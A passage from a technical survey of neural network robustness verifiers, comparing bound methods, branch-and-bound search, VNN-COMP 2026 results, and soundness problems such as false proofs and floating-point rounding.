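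They ran eight fast verifiers on 44 networks with an 80 GB graphics card and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. For five of the verifiers, these were the largest networks that any program completed:

| Method | Largest network with Scepter | Largest with any earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | VGG-16, 13.6 million neurons | VGG-16, 13.6 million |
| CROWN-IBP | VGG-16, 13.6 million | VGG-16, 13.6 million |
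| BoxPoly | VGG-16, 13.6 million | ResNet50, 2.94 million |
| DeepPoly | VGG-16, 13.6 million | ResNet34, 0.97 million |
| DeepZ | ResNet18, 0.56 million | about 0.07 million |

BoxPoly is DeepPoly with an interval check that skips neurons already known to be stable, much as GPUPoly does.

Zonotopes usually need fewer resources than linear bounds, but by this measure the order is reversed. The largest network DeepZ can handle is about 24 times smaller than the largest DeepPoly can handle, even though both run through the same framework. Memory is the likely cause. A zonotope describes each neuron by a formula in shared noise variables, and every unstable ReLU adds a new variable. After 100,000 unstable ReLUs, a layer of 65,536 neurons could need 6.6 billion coefficients, or 26 GB, and the verifier needs the whole layer before it can move on to the next. DeepPoly's back-substitution treats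 each neuron separately, so the verifier can substitute a small group of neurons back to the input, keep two numbers for each, and free the memory before starting on the next group.

For ResNet50 and VGG-16, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues report times and memory use but not how many images the bounds certify, so a completed run doesn't show that the method proved anything. They also ran the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN, but it exhausted the card's memory on ResNet50 and timed out on VGG-16, so it gives no precision figure for comparison. So far, the fast methods can be ranked on networks of this size only by whether they run. ResNet34 is the largest network for which these studies report both running times and certified accuracy.

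The ranking of programs can also change with network size, even when they compute the same bounds. On networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, Scepter computes DeepPoly bounds on average 8.5 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, and 6.0 times faster than GPUPoly. On networks with 100,000 to 1 million neurons, it is 1.9 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 9.3 times faster than GPUPoly. So GPUPoly is somewhat faster than auto_LiRPA on the small networks and probably several times slower on the large ones, although the 1.9 average leaves out one network that auto_LiRPA didn't complete.

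Computing bounds faster can lead to more proofs when a verifier splits the input region and bounds each part separately. With Scepter's DeepPoly, a splitting procedure proved all 80 stability properties of a small network that controls a quadrotor, within 25 seconds per property. The same procedure proved 12 with auto_LiRPA's DeepPoly in the same time. Both used the same relaxation, so Scepter's 68 additional proofs came from speed alone.

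### Transformers

The argument for ranking linear bounds above zonotopes concerns ReLUs, so it may not apply to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An attention layer multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then turns the results into weights with the softmax function. A verifier needs a relaxation for each of these operations, and a method that handles ReLUs well may not handle products well.

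Take a = 1 + 0.1e and b = 1 − 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − 0.01e², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval bounds give 0.81 to 1.21. The standard linear bounds for a product are

0.9a + 0.9b − 0.81 ≤ ab ≤ 0.9a + 1.1b − 0.99,

and substituting the formulas for a and b gives 0.99 to 1.03. A zonotope represents both factors in terms of e, so it can multiply them out. The terms in e cancel, and since e² lies between 0 and 1, the result is exactly 0.99 to 1. In this case the supposedly looser method is the tighter one.

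*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) found a large advantage of this kind in practice. Its zonotope verifier, DeepT, certified average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art, which used CROWN-style linear bounds. DeepT also certified long sentences in which any word could be replaced by a synonym. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

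This result doesn't prove that zonotopes are the better relaxation for transformers, because DeepT's advantage may come partly from a shortcut in earlier CROWN-style verifiers. Attention links every word in a sentence to every other, which makes full back-substitution very slow, so those verifiers carried linear bounds forward through the attention layers and substituted back only through the rest. The advantage may also come partly from how each method treats products and softmax. A single ratio also doesn't show how the advantage changes with depth. According to the project's code repository, *DeepT*, a graphics card with 11 GB of memory is enough for the faster version of DeepT and for CROWN-BaF, one of the CROWN-style baselines, while the full set of experiments needs 24 GB.

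Later work hasn't settled the question. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a zonotope-based verifier on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It certifies 95–98% of 100 samples at 0.7 seconds each, while α-CROWN certifies eight or nine of 10 samples at about 11 seconds each. The paper warns that these results aren't directly comparable. α-CROWN ran on fewer samples, without tuning or a graphics card, and on a version of the model with a different activation function.

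The paper does identify one structural difference. Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, which its zonotope method can use but CROWN cannot, even with optimised slopes. The same zonotope construction takes about 18 seconds per sample on the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using a single processor core.

Verifiers based on convex bounds have also continued to improve. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) observe in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that existing convex bounds for transformers are efficient but often too loose, and they propose a more precise method. DeepT's factor of 28 is relative to the linear bounds of 2021, so better bounds could reduce it.

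### Where the rankings held and where they failed

The table below gives the pairwise rankings. Unless a cell is marked otherwise, percentages are certified accuracies, and both figures in each pair come from the same trained network. The figures for FCNNa and CNNa to CNNd come from Li and colleagues' benchmark, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. ConvSmall is the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, tested at 2/255. Salman and colleagues also found that their layer-wise LP, LP-ALL, had a larger mean radius than zonotope bounds on every convolutional network they tested.

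| Ranking | Held | Gap vanished | Reversed | Cause of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes prove more than intervals | CNNa, PGD: 3% against 0% | CNNd, PGD: 0% each, with zonotopes timing out | CNNa for CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP-trained: 26% against 34% | Looseness |
| Linear bound propagation proves more than zonotopes | CNNa, PGD: 8% against 3% | FCNNa for CIFAR-10, PGD: 15% each | Transformers: average radius 28 times larger with zonotopes | Unclear: looser treatment of attention, or the forward shortcut |
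| Linear bound propagation proves more than intervals | Mean over Neuton's 32 networks: 74% against 23% | Networks on which a substitution depth of zero was enough | CROWN-IBP-trained: 7% against 85% on CNNb for MNIST, 0% against 28% on CNNd for CIFAR-10 | Looseness on CNNb; time or memory on CNNd |
| Full linear bound propagation proves more than CROWN-IBP | ResNet18: 64.8% against 0% after PGD, 26.8% against 13.8% after DiffAI | IBP_large_8_255, CROWN-IBP-trained: 33.0% against 32.9% | CNNb for MNIST, CROWN-IBP-trained: 7% against 71% | Looseness, probably avoidable by keeping the best bound from each step |
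| Layer-wise LP proves more than linear bound propagation | ConvSmall: 37.3% against 35.9% | FCNNa for CIFAR-10, PGD: 15% each | CNNa for CIFAR-10, PGD: 0% against 8% | Time |
| Multi-neuron relaxation proves more than linear bound propagation | ConvSmall: 44.6% against 35.9% | FCNNa for CIFAR-10, PGD: 15% each | CNNa for CIFAR-10, PGD: 0% against 8% | Time |
| Zonotopes cost less than linear bound propagation | 27 of Neuton's 32 networks | ConvSmall for CIFAR-10, normal training: 3.7 s each per batch | ConvSuper, DiffAI: 115 s against 71 s per batch; on VGG-16, only linear bound propagation finished | Probably memory on VGG-16; unclear on ConvSuper |

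## What do competitions and studies of complete verifiers add?

Most of the rankings so far concern verifiers that compute one bound for the whole perturbation region. A complete verifier's branch-and-bound search tries again on smaller pieces of the problem, so a bound that proves nothing in a single attempt can still be useful.

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compares eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

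### Branch and bound, step by step

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how the search works. It has y₁ = ReLU(z₁) and y₂ = ReLU(z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs are between −1 and 1. The property y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.5 is true, but a single run of linear bound propagation can't prove it.

1. The search starts with the whole box. The bound of 3 is above 2.5, so it proves nothing, and an attack finds no counterexample.
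2. The search splits on the sign of z₁. If z₁ ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and the sum is at most 2, which settles this case. If z₁ ≥ 0, then y₁ = z₁ and the bound is x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. This reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the case stays open.
3. The search splits the open case on the sign of z₂. If z₂ ≥ 0, the sum is 2x₁. If z₂ ≤ 0, it is x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2.

The three settled cases cover the whole box, so the property holds. The proof took five calls to a verifier that had failed on the first. If an attack had found a counterexample in any of the cases, the search would have stopped and reported that the property is false. A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases, so the search must end, but it can easily take too long to be practical.

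Within each case, the verifier also needs to use the condition that defines it. When z₁ ≥ 0, y₁ equals x₁ + x₂, which can be as low as −2 over the whole box but never falls below 0 within the case. β-CROWN handles this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z₁ is not negative in this case,

x₁ + x₂ ≥ (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂).

For β between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at least −2(1 − β) over the box, so β = 1 gives the exact bound of 0. Without these conditions, a search could split every neuron and still fail to decide whether the property holds.

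Some tools cut the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting neurons. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. It is much less effective for an image with thousands of coordinates, because each cut narrows the range of only one coordinate.

### Why a looser bound can win

If every case needs d levels of splitting, the search calls the verifier 2^(d+1) − 1 times. As an invented example, suppose a fast verifier takes 0.01 seconds per call and needs ten levels of splitting, while a tight one takes 10 seconds per call and needs three. The search calls the fast verifier 2,047 times, which takes about 20 seconds, and the tight one 15 times, which takes 150 seconds.

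Each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so the tight verifier, which is 1,000 times slower per call, has to save about ten levels to match the fast verifier's total time. If the fast verifier needed 14 levels, it would take 328 seconds, and the tight verifier would be faster. GPUs give bound propagation a further advantage, because they can process many cases at once.

In an extreme example from the 2026 competition, splitting made up for loose bounds. A new tool called Agate split the inputs and used interval bounds, which are usually among the loosest. It proved 85 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that the leading tools proved. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, proved 54. Hardware may explain some of the difference, since Agate ran on a GPU and SuperSimple on CPUs, but more computing power alone would not make interval bounds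 tighter than α-CROWN's.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

König and colleagues took 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from public repositories and tried to verify 100 images for each network. Their main experiment used a radius of ε = 0.012, and they repeated it at eight other radii between 0.004 and 0.04. Every tool ran with its default settings and a limit of one hour per instance. The five CPU tools had one core and 3 GB of memory each, and the three GPU tools used a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

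The study measures a verifier's contribution in two ways. Its marginal contribution is the number of instances that it alone solves in the comparison. Its Shapley value is the number of instances it adds to a collection of verifiers, averaged over every order in which the verifiers could be added. For counts of solved instances, this is the same as splitting the credit for each instance equally among the verifiers that solve it.

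The table covers the ReLU networks without max pooling, with 2,500 instances per dataset at each radius. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples. "Alone" means that no other tool in the same hardware group solved the instance.

| Verifier | Group | MNIST, ε = 0.012: solved / alone | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.012: solved / alone | Alone over nine radii: MNIST / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 / 23 | 307 / 0 | 103 / 0 |
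| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 / 20 | 400 / 0 | 784 / 8 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 / 26 | 915 / 119 | 212 / 1,059 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 / 18 | 76 / 8 | 288 / 61 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 / 16 | 841 / 31 | 411 / 365 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 / 8 | 2,332 / 250 | 287 / 2,251 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 / 0 | 1,828 / 7 | 6 / 72 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 / 18 | 1,639 / 20 | 110 / 170 |

König and colleagues conclude that the verifiers complement one another and that none dominates. The table supports this, since a different tool leads in each group on each dataset. But combining tools helps less in practice than this may suggest. At ε = 0.012, the best single tool solves 94% to 99% of the instances that its whole group solves. Running VeriNet and nnenum for half an hour each solves 1,817 MNIST instances, only 18 more than VeriNet solves alone in an hour.

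High Shapley values are not evidence that tools complement each other. On MNIST networks with sigmoid activations, β-CROWN and MN-BaB solve 306 and 305 instances, with marginal contributions of only 2 and 1, so the tools overlap almost completely. The study takes their equal Shapley values as a sign of complementarity, but two tools that solved exactly the same instances would also receive equal values.

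Some of the differences also come from software compatibility. On the CIFAR-10 networks, each CPU tool failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances because of an error other than a timeout or running out of memory. β-CROWN and MN-BaB also returned many undefined errors there, which probably explains much of BaDNB's lead. Neurify missed many MNIST instances because it couldn't read the input format.

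Counting solved instances also favours tools that are good at finding counterexamples. The GPU tools solved 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances between them, 2,262 by finding a counterexample and only 102 by proving robustness. Among the CPU tools, nnenum solved the fewest CIFAR-10 instances (76) but proved the most images robust (26). Neurify solved 915 instances but proved only 20 images robust.

A long search seems to add little for β-CROWN. To compare CPU and GPU tools at equal cost, König and colleagues used cloud prices to divide the GPU tools' time limit by 46.9, which left about 77 seconds. β-CROWN lost only two of the 2,247 MNIST instances and nine of the 1,828 CIFAR-10 instances it had solved under the full limit. The CPU tools were not redundant at this equal cost, since one of them, Marabou, solved the most MNIST instances that no other tool solved across the nine radii.

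König and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 competition and got a different result. Among the GPU tools, only β-CROWN (entered as α,β-CROWN) solved any instances that the others did not. They attribute the difference mainly to the competition's smaller set of networks, which included 17 image classifiers. Tuning may also have contributed, since competition teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks.

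### How the competition works

Teams choose one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU. The other two have fewer CPUs but include a GPU, a V100 in one and an A10G in the other. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the A10G machine. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. Many of the image benchmarks allow about 100 seconds per instance.

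A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the scores across benchmarks.

The 2024 edition introduced two tracks. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track contains the rest. Faster tools still earned a bonus that year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 edition dropped the bonus, so a tool that finishes just within the time limit now scores as much as one that finishes immediately. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, and the number of ranked tools grew from 7 to 13.

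These are the first nine places in the 2026 regular track, which had 3,373 instances. A star set describes a layer's possible values by linear constraints on shared variables. It is more flexible than a zonotope, but computing exact limits from it requires solving linear programs.

| Place, 2026 (2025) | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Source of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | Linear bound propagation with optimised slopes and cuts |
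| 2 (new) | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets |
| 3 (3) | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | Zonotopes |
| 4 (2) | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | Network abstraction and linear programs |
| 5 (5) | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | Star sets |
| 6 (4) | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | Zonotopes |
| 7 (new) | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | Linear bound propagation |
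| 8 (new) | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | Star sets, zonotopes, intervals |
| 9 (new) | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | CROWN, then α-CROWN |

All of these tools rely on incomplete bounds. Even when α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver on a small network, it first computes bounds on the hidden neurons with α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

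The ranking is still poor evidence about the bounds themselves. PyRAT kept third place, but ran on the CPU machine in 2025 and the A10G machine in 2026. Vibecheck combines so many techniques that its second place can't be credited to any one of them.

The scoring also distorts the comparison. Bright and n2v have almost the same score, although Bright proves 62% more properties. One instance is worth 8.3 points on a control benchmark with 12 instances but 0.09 on a text-classification benchmark with 1,080. NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT if its penalised answers had counted as unsolved.

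### Convolutional, residual and transformer networks

The next table counts only proofs, which depend on bounds more directly than the scores do. A dash means the tool doesn't appear in that benchmark's results.

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaroom | Convolutional | 100 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 92 | – |
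| Challenging certified training | Convolutional | 60 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 200 | 127 | 125 | 104 | 88 | 93 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual | 200 | 139 | 139 | 100 | 75 | 80 | 0 |
| YOLO | Residual, object detection | 72 | 66 | 64 | 64 | 50 | – | 8 |
| ViT | Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 63 | 70 | – | – |

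The choice of tool makes little difference on Metaroom, where the camera moves by tiny amounts, but it matters a lot on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet residual networks, where α,β-CROWN proves 266 properties and PyRAT proves 163. NNV's proofs should be read with some caution because one of its methods, intended for larger networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results don't list these separately.

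In the competition, α,β-CROWN proves all 18 properties for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, far more than the networks in most verifier comparisons. It timed out on VGG-16 in the Scepter experiments, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the competition's properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing only a few pixels leaves far fewer neurons unstable, so success on this benchmark doesn't show that a tool can handle ordinary robustness questions at that size.

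The transformer results conflict with the large advantage for zonotopes that Bonaert and colleagues found in 2021. α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proves 123 properties, while the zonotope-based PyRAT proves 70. The benchmark's designers had removed instances that a CROWN-like method could easily prove, so the selection didn't favour linear bounds. But the designers were the α,β-CROWN team, and their tool can also branch on the nonlinear operations in attention layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation. Both networks are very small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

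Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than any other tool. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT's result reduced α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5.

The certified-training benchmark shows where complete verification still runs out of time. Its six networks come from recent training methods that aim to make proofs easier. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were:

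| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

Even after this much computation, it is unclear which network is more robust. The wider network looks less robust, but if the timeouts are counted as possibly robust, its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, which overlaps with the narrower network's range of 66.04% to 72.62%. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of the images timed out on either version.

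### How much does the first bound settle?

The competition's tables give each tool's verdicts and running times, but not whether a proof came from the first bound or from a later split. Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN comes closest to an ablation. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. α,β-CROWN starts from the same kind of bounds and adds splitting, cuts and other refinements.

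SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. On these networks, a simple attack settles most of the false properties, while most of the true ones need more than a first bound. The share varies widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware images) | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 21 | 25 |
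| Distribution shift (altered handwritten digits) | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP (text classification) | 161 | 418 |
| ReluSplitter | 28 | 96 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 0 | 266 |

The overall figure of 27% probably understates what first bounds can prove. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so α-CROWN may have run out of time on large networks. SuperSimple returned no correct result on eight of the 24 benchmarks. On the other 16, it proved 34% as many properties as α,β-CROWN.

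The selection of images also lowers SuperSimple's share. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple's zeros there don't mean that first bounds are useless on residual networks. If we leave out these two benchmarks as well, its share rises to 41%. The first bound would account for a larger share of the proofs in a certified-accuracy study, which doesn't remove easy images.

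The ReluSplitter benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of loose bounds. Its designers took older verification problems and rewrote the networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, a stable neuron y = z with z between 0 and 2 can become

y = 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z),

which has the same value but contains two unstable ReLUs. At z = 1 the true value is 1, but the triangle relaxation now allows anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

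The rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original, so any extra difficulty comes from the verifier. On this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances. PyRAT proved 70 of the 96 true properties, and SuperSimple proved 28.

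## How far can the reported results be trusted to be correct?

A count of proofs is useful only if the proofs are correct, and a verifier can raise its count by issuing incorrect ones. For example, none of the 17 verifiers in Li and colleagues' benchmark certified any images for the PGD-trained CNNd on CIFAR-10. A program that ran a PGD attack and answered "robust" whenever the attack failed would certify 41% of the images and rank first. No result in the benchmark could refute those certificates, because only a successful attack is evidence against a certificate.

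A bug or a rounding error can make even a verifier designed to be correct report that an image is robust when it isn't. Such errors raise the verifier's score most on hard images, where attacks fail and no other tool gives an answer to compare against.

Agreement between tools is weak evidence that a result is correct, since tools that use the same method or library can share a mistake. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annual competition treats a property as true if no tool finds a valid counterexample. It also reports that the 2025 competition settled disagreements over numerical tolerance by majority vote.

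### Problems with known answers

One remedy is to build verification problems whose correct answers are known from how they were built. Troxell and colleagues describe nine ways to do this, covering fully connected, convolutional, attention and polynomial networks. In one, the true class's score contains differences of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c, which can't be negative because ReLU is a non-decreasing function.

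For example, let the true class score

0.1 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5),

with s between −1 and 1, and let every rival score 0. The margin is always at least 0.1. Interval bounds treat the two ReLUs as unrelated and give −0.4. The triangle relaxation gives −0.025, at s = −0.5, so the layer-wise LP also returns "unknown". The problem is hard for a verifier but easy for a person, and its difficulty grows with the number of pairs.

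Another construction uses a mixed-integer program to compute the exact radius r*, the smallest at which another class's score can equal the true class's. An instance is robust if its ε is below r* and non-robust if its ε is above r*.

Troxell and colleagues ran five complete verifiers on 225 robust instances, using a CPU server and a limit of 600 seconds per instance:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called non-robust | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
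|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

When an instance is neither certified nor successfully attacked, either the verifier or the attack has failed. Knowing the correct answer also makes it possible to tell which. α,β-CROWN timed out on 32 instances that are robust, so those timeouts must be failures of the verifier.

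The eight wrong answers are claims that a robust network is not robust. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerance. Several verifiers gave this wrong answer when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius, where the worst input in the box is only just classified correctly. A solver that accepts small violations of its constraints can then report a counterexample that doesn't exist.

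The 225 labels are not equally certain. The 31 exact-radius labels depend on a mixed-integer solver, which has its own tolerances, and some instances use 0.9999 times the radius it computed. For the 22 polynomial networks, the team searched for a boundary crossing from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if the search found none, which is the same kind of evidence as a failed attack. The other 172 labels follow from mathematical arguments.

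### A bug that produced false proofs

A test set containing only robust instances can't reveal false proofs of robustness, because a program that always answered "robust" would get all 225 right. Troxell and colleagues found their most serious error only when they also tested non-robust instances, with ε above the exact radius.

The error was in how one verifier combined its results for different rival classes. A verifier has to rule out every rival before it reports "robust", but this one's mixed-integer preprocessing step seemed to return only the result for the last rival it checked. If an earlier rival could win but the last one couldn't, the verifier could report a proof of robustness for an input with a known adversarial example.

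The bug appeared only when that preprocessing step was switched on and an earlier competing class could outscore the correct class but the last one couldn't. The developers have since fixed it. The paper withholds the verifier's name for anonymous review, so readers can't tell which published results the bug may have affected.

*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents SoundnessBench, a benchmark for detecting false proofs. It contains instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any proof of such an instance is false. The competition's version includes counterexamples meant to be hard for PGD to find. This matters because many verifiers run an attack first, and an easy counterexample would end the run before the faulty part of the program could produce a proof.

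A test can also reveal an error when the right answer is unknown. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) recommends testing verifiers this way with ReluSplitter, which rewrites networks without changing their function. If a verifier reports that the original network is robust and the rewritten one is not, one of the answers must be wrong. This test doesn't detect mistakes that affect both versions.

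### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition recorded 1,135 answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The table lists every tool with at least one such answer. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Tool | Place | Accepted answers | Incorrect or without a valid counterexample | Share of the two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 | 79% |
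| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so not all of these entries are false proofs. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, so most of its 955 entries are probably violations it reported without valid evidence. A fault in its output format could be the cause. For NeuralSAT and nnenum, the totals don't show how many proofs were false.

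The five tools without an entry (Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v) may still have made mistakes, because the organisers can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For example, nobody could check ACT's 200 proofs on the transformer benchmark this way.

Even a counterexample can be disputed. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, but a tool still got full points if the network's output missed the required violation by no more than 0.0001. Such an answer no longer counted against another tool's proof, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points.

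The competition also included a benchmark with known answers, SAT ReLU, which turns 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small networks. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using such known answers as ground truth in future, which suggests the 2026 scores didn't use them. A longer-term goal is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would expose false proofs even on problems that no other tool can solve.

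### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A verifier without bugs can still prove a statement about the wrong object. The theorems behind incomplete verifiers concern networks that compute with real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, the whole numbers just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 are spaced two apart. Suppose a margin is

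2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5.

In real arithmetic this equals 0.5, so the input is classified correctly. A single-precision program that works from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and ends with −0.5, so it misclassifies the input. If it subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1, it gets 0.5 again. The result depends on the order of the operations, which can differ between processors and even between two runs on the same graphics card.

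Rounding can also cause errors with ordinary numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) examines the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in real arithmetic. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. For the second input, adding 1 takes the denominator above 16, where single-precision numbers are spaced twice as far apart as just below it, and rounding makes the denominator slightly too large. The error is tiny, but a proof that assumes the function never decreases would be wrong for the single-precision version.

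### What outward rounding covers

A verifier can protect its own calculations with outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up whenever the number format can't represent them exactly. In the example, the interval for 2²⁴ + 1 becomes 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0 to 2. This interval contains both the real value, 1, and the rounded value, 0.

Salman and colleagues credit DeepZ and DeepPoly with this protection, but not Fast-Lin and CROWN. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) also credits CROWN and α-CROWN with it. Because the two accounts conflict, anyone who needs this protection should check the program itself.

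Outward rounding seems to reduce precision very little, since DeepPoly certified at least as many images as CROWN on all 14 networks in Li and colleagues' paper. It should roughly double the arithmetic during back-substitution, because the verifier has to keep a lower and an upper value for each coefficient. The benchmark's running times don't isolate this effect, because they also reflect differences between the two programs.

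Outward rounding still doesn't guarantee anything about the network as it runs on a particular machine. If the verifier adds the terms in the other order, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, every step is exact and the interval contains only the number 1. A program that uses the first order outputs 0, which is outside this interval. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds the real-number result. Bounding the computed results too requires knowing which orders of operations give the smallest and largest values.

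One study tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in a particular computing environment. Every verifier gave guarantees that didn't hold for the deployed network. Verifying in higher precision would not have helped, because the deployed program's computation would still have differed from the one verified.

This is a serious problem for someone who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier. It is much weaker evidence about ordinarily trained networks, because the attack requires control over the network and knowledge of the environment. It also gives no reason to prefer one verifier over another, since they all failed.

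Checking the deployed program directly is not yet a practical alternative. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 problems taken from neural network code, all with known answers. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding error can be bounded in advance.

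### Could the known errors change a ranking?

In the competition, penalties put NeuralSAT behind PyRAT. NeuralSAT still has 53 more proofs than PyRAT, but the organisers rejected more than 53 of its answers, so this lead is too small to rely on without an independent check of the proofs.

If the organisers struck out all 200 of ACT's unchecked proofs, the first four places would stay the same. α,β-CROWN would gain 38.5 points and Vibecheck about 35. ACT would lose 100 points but still finish ahead of nnenum.

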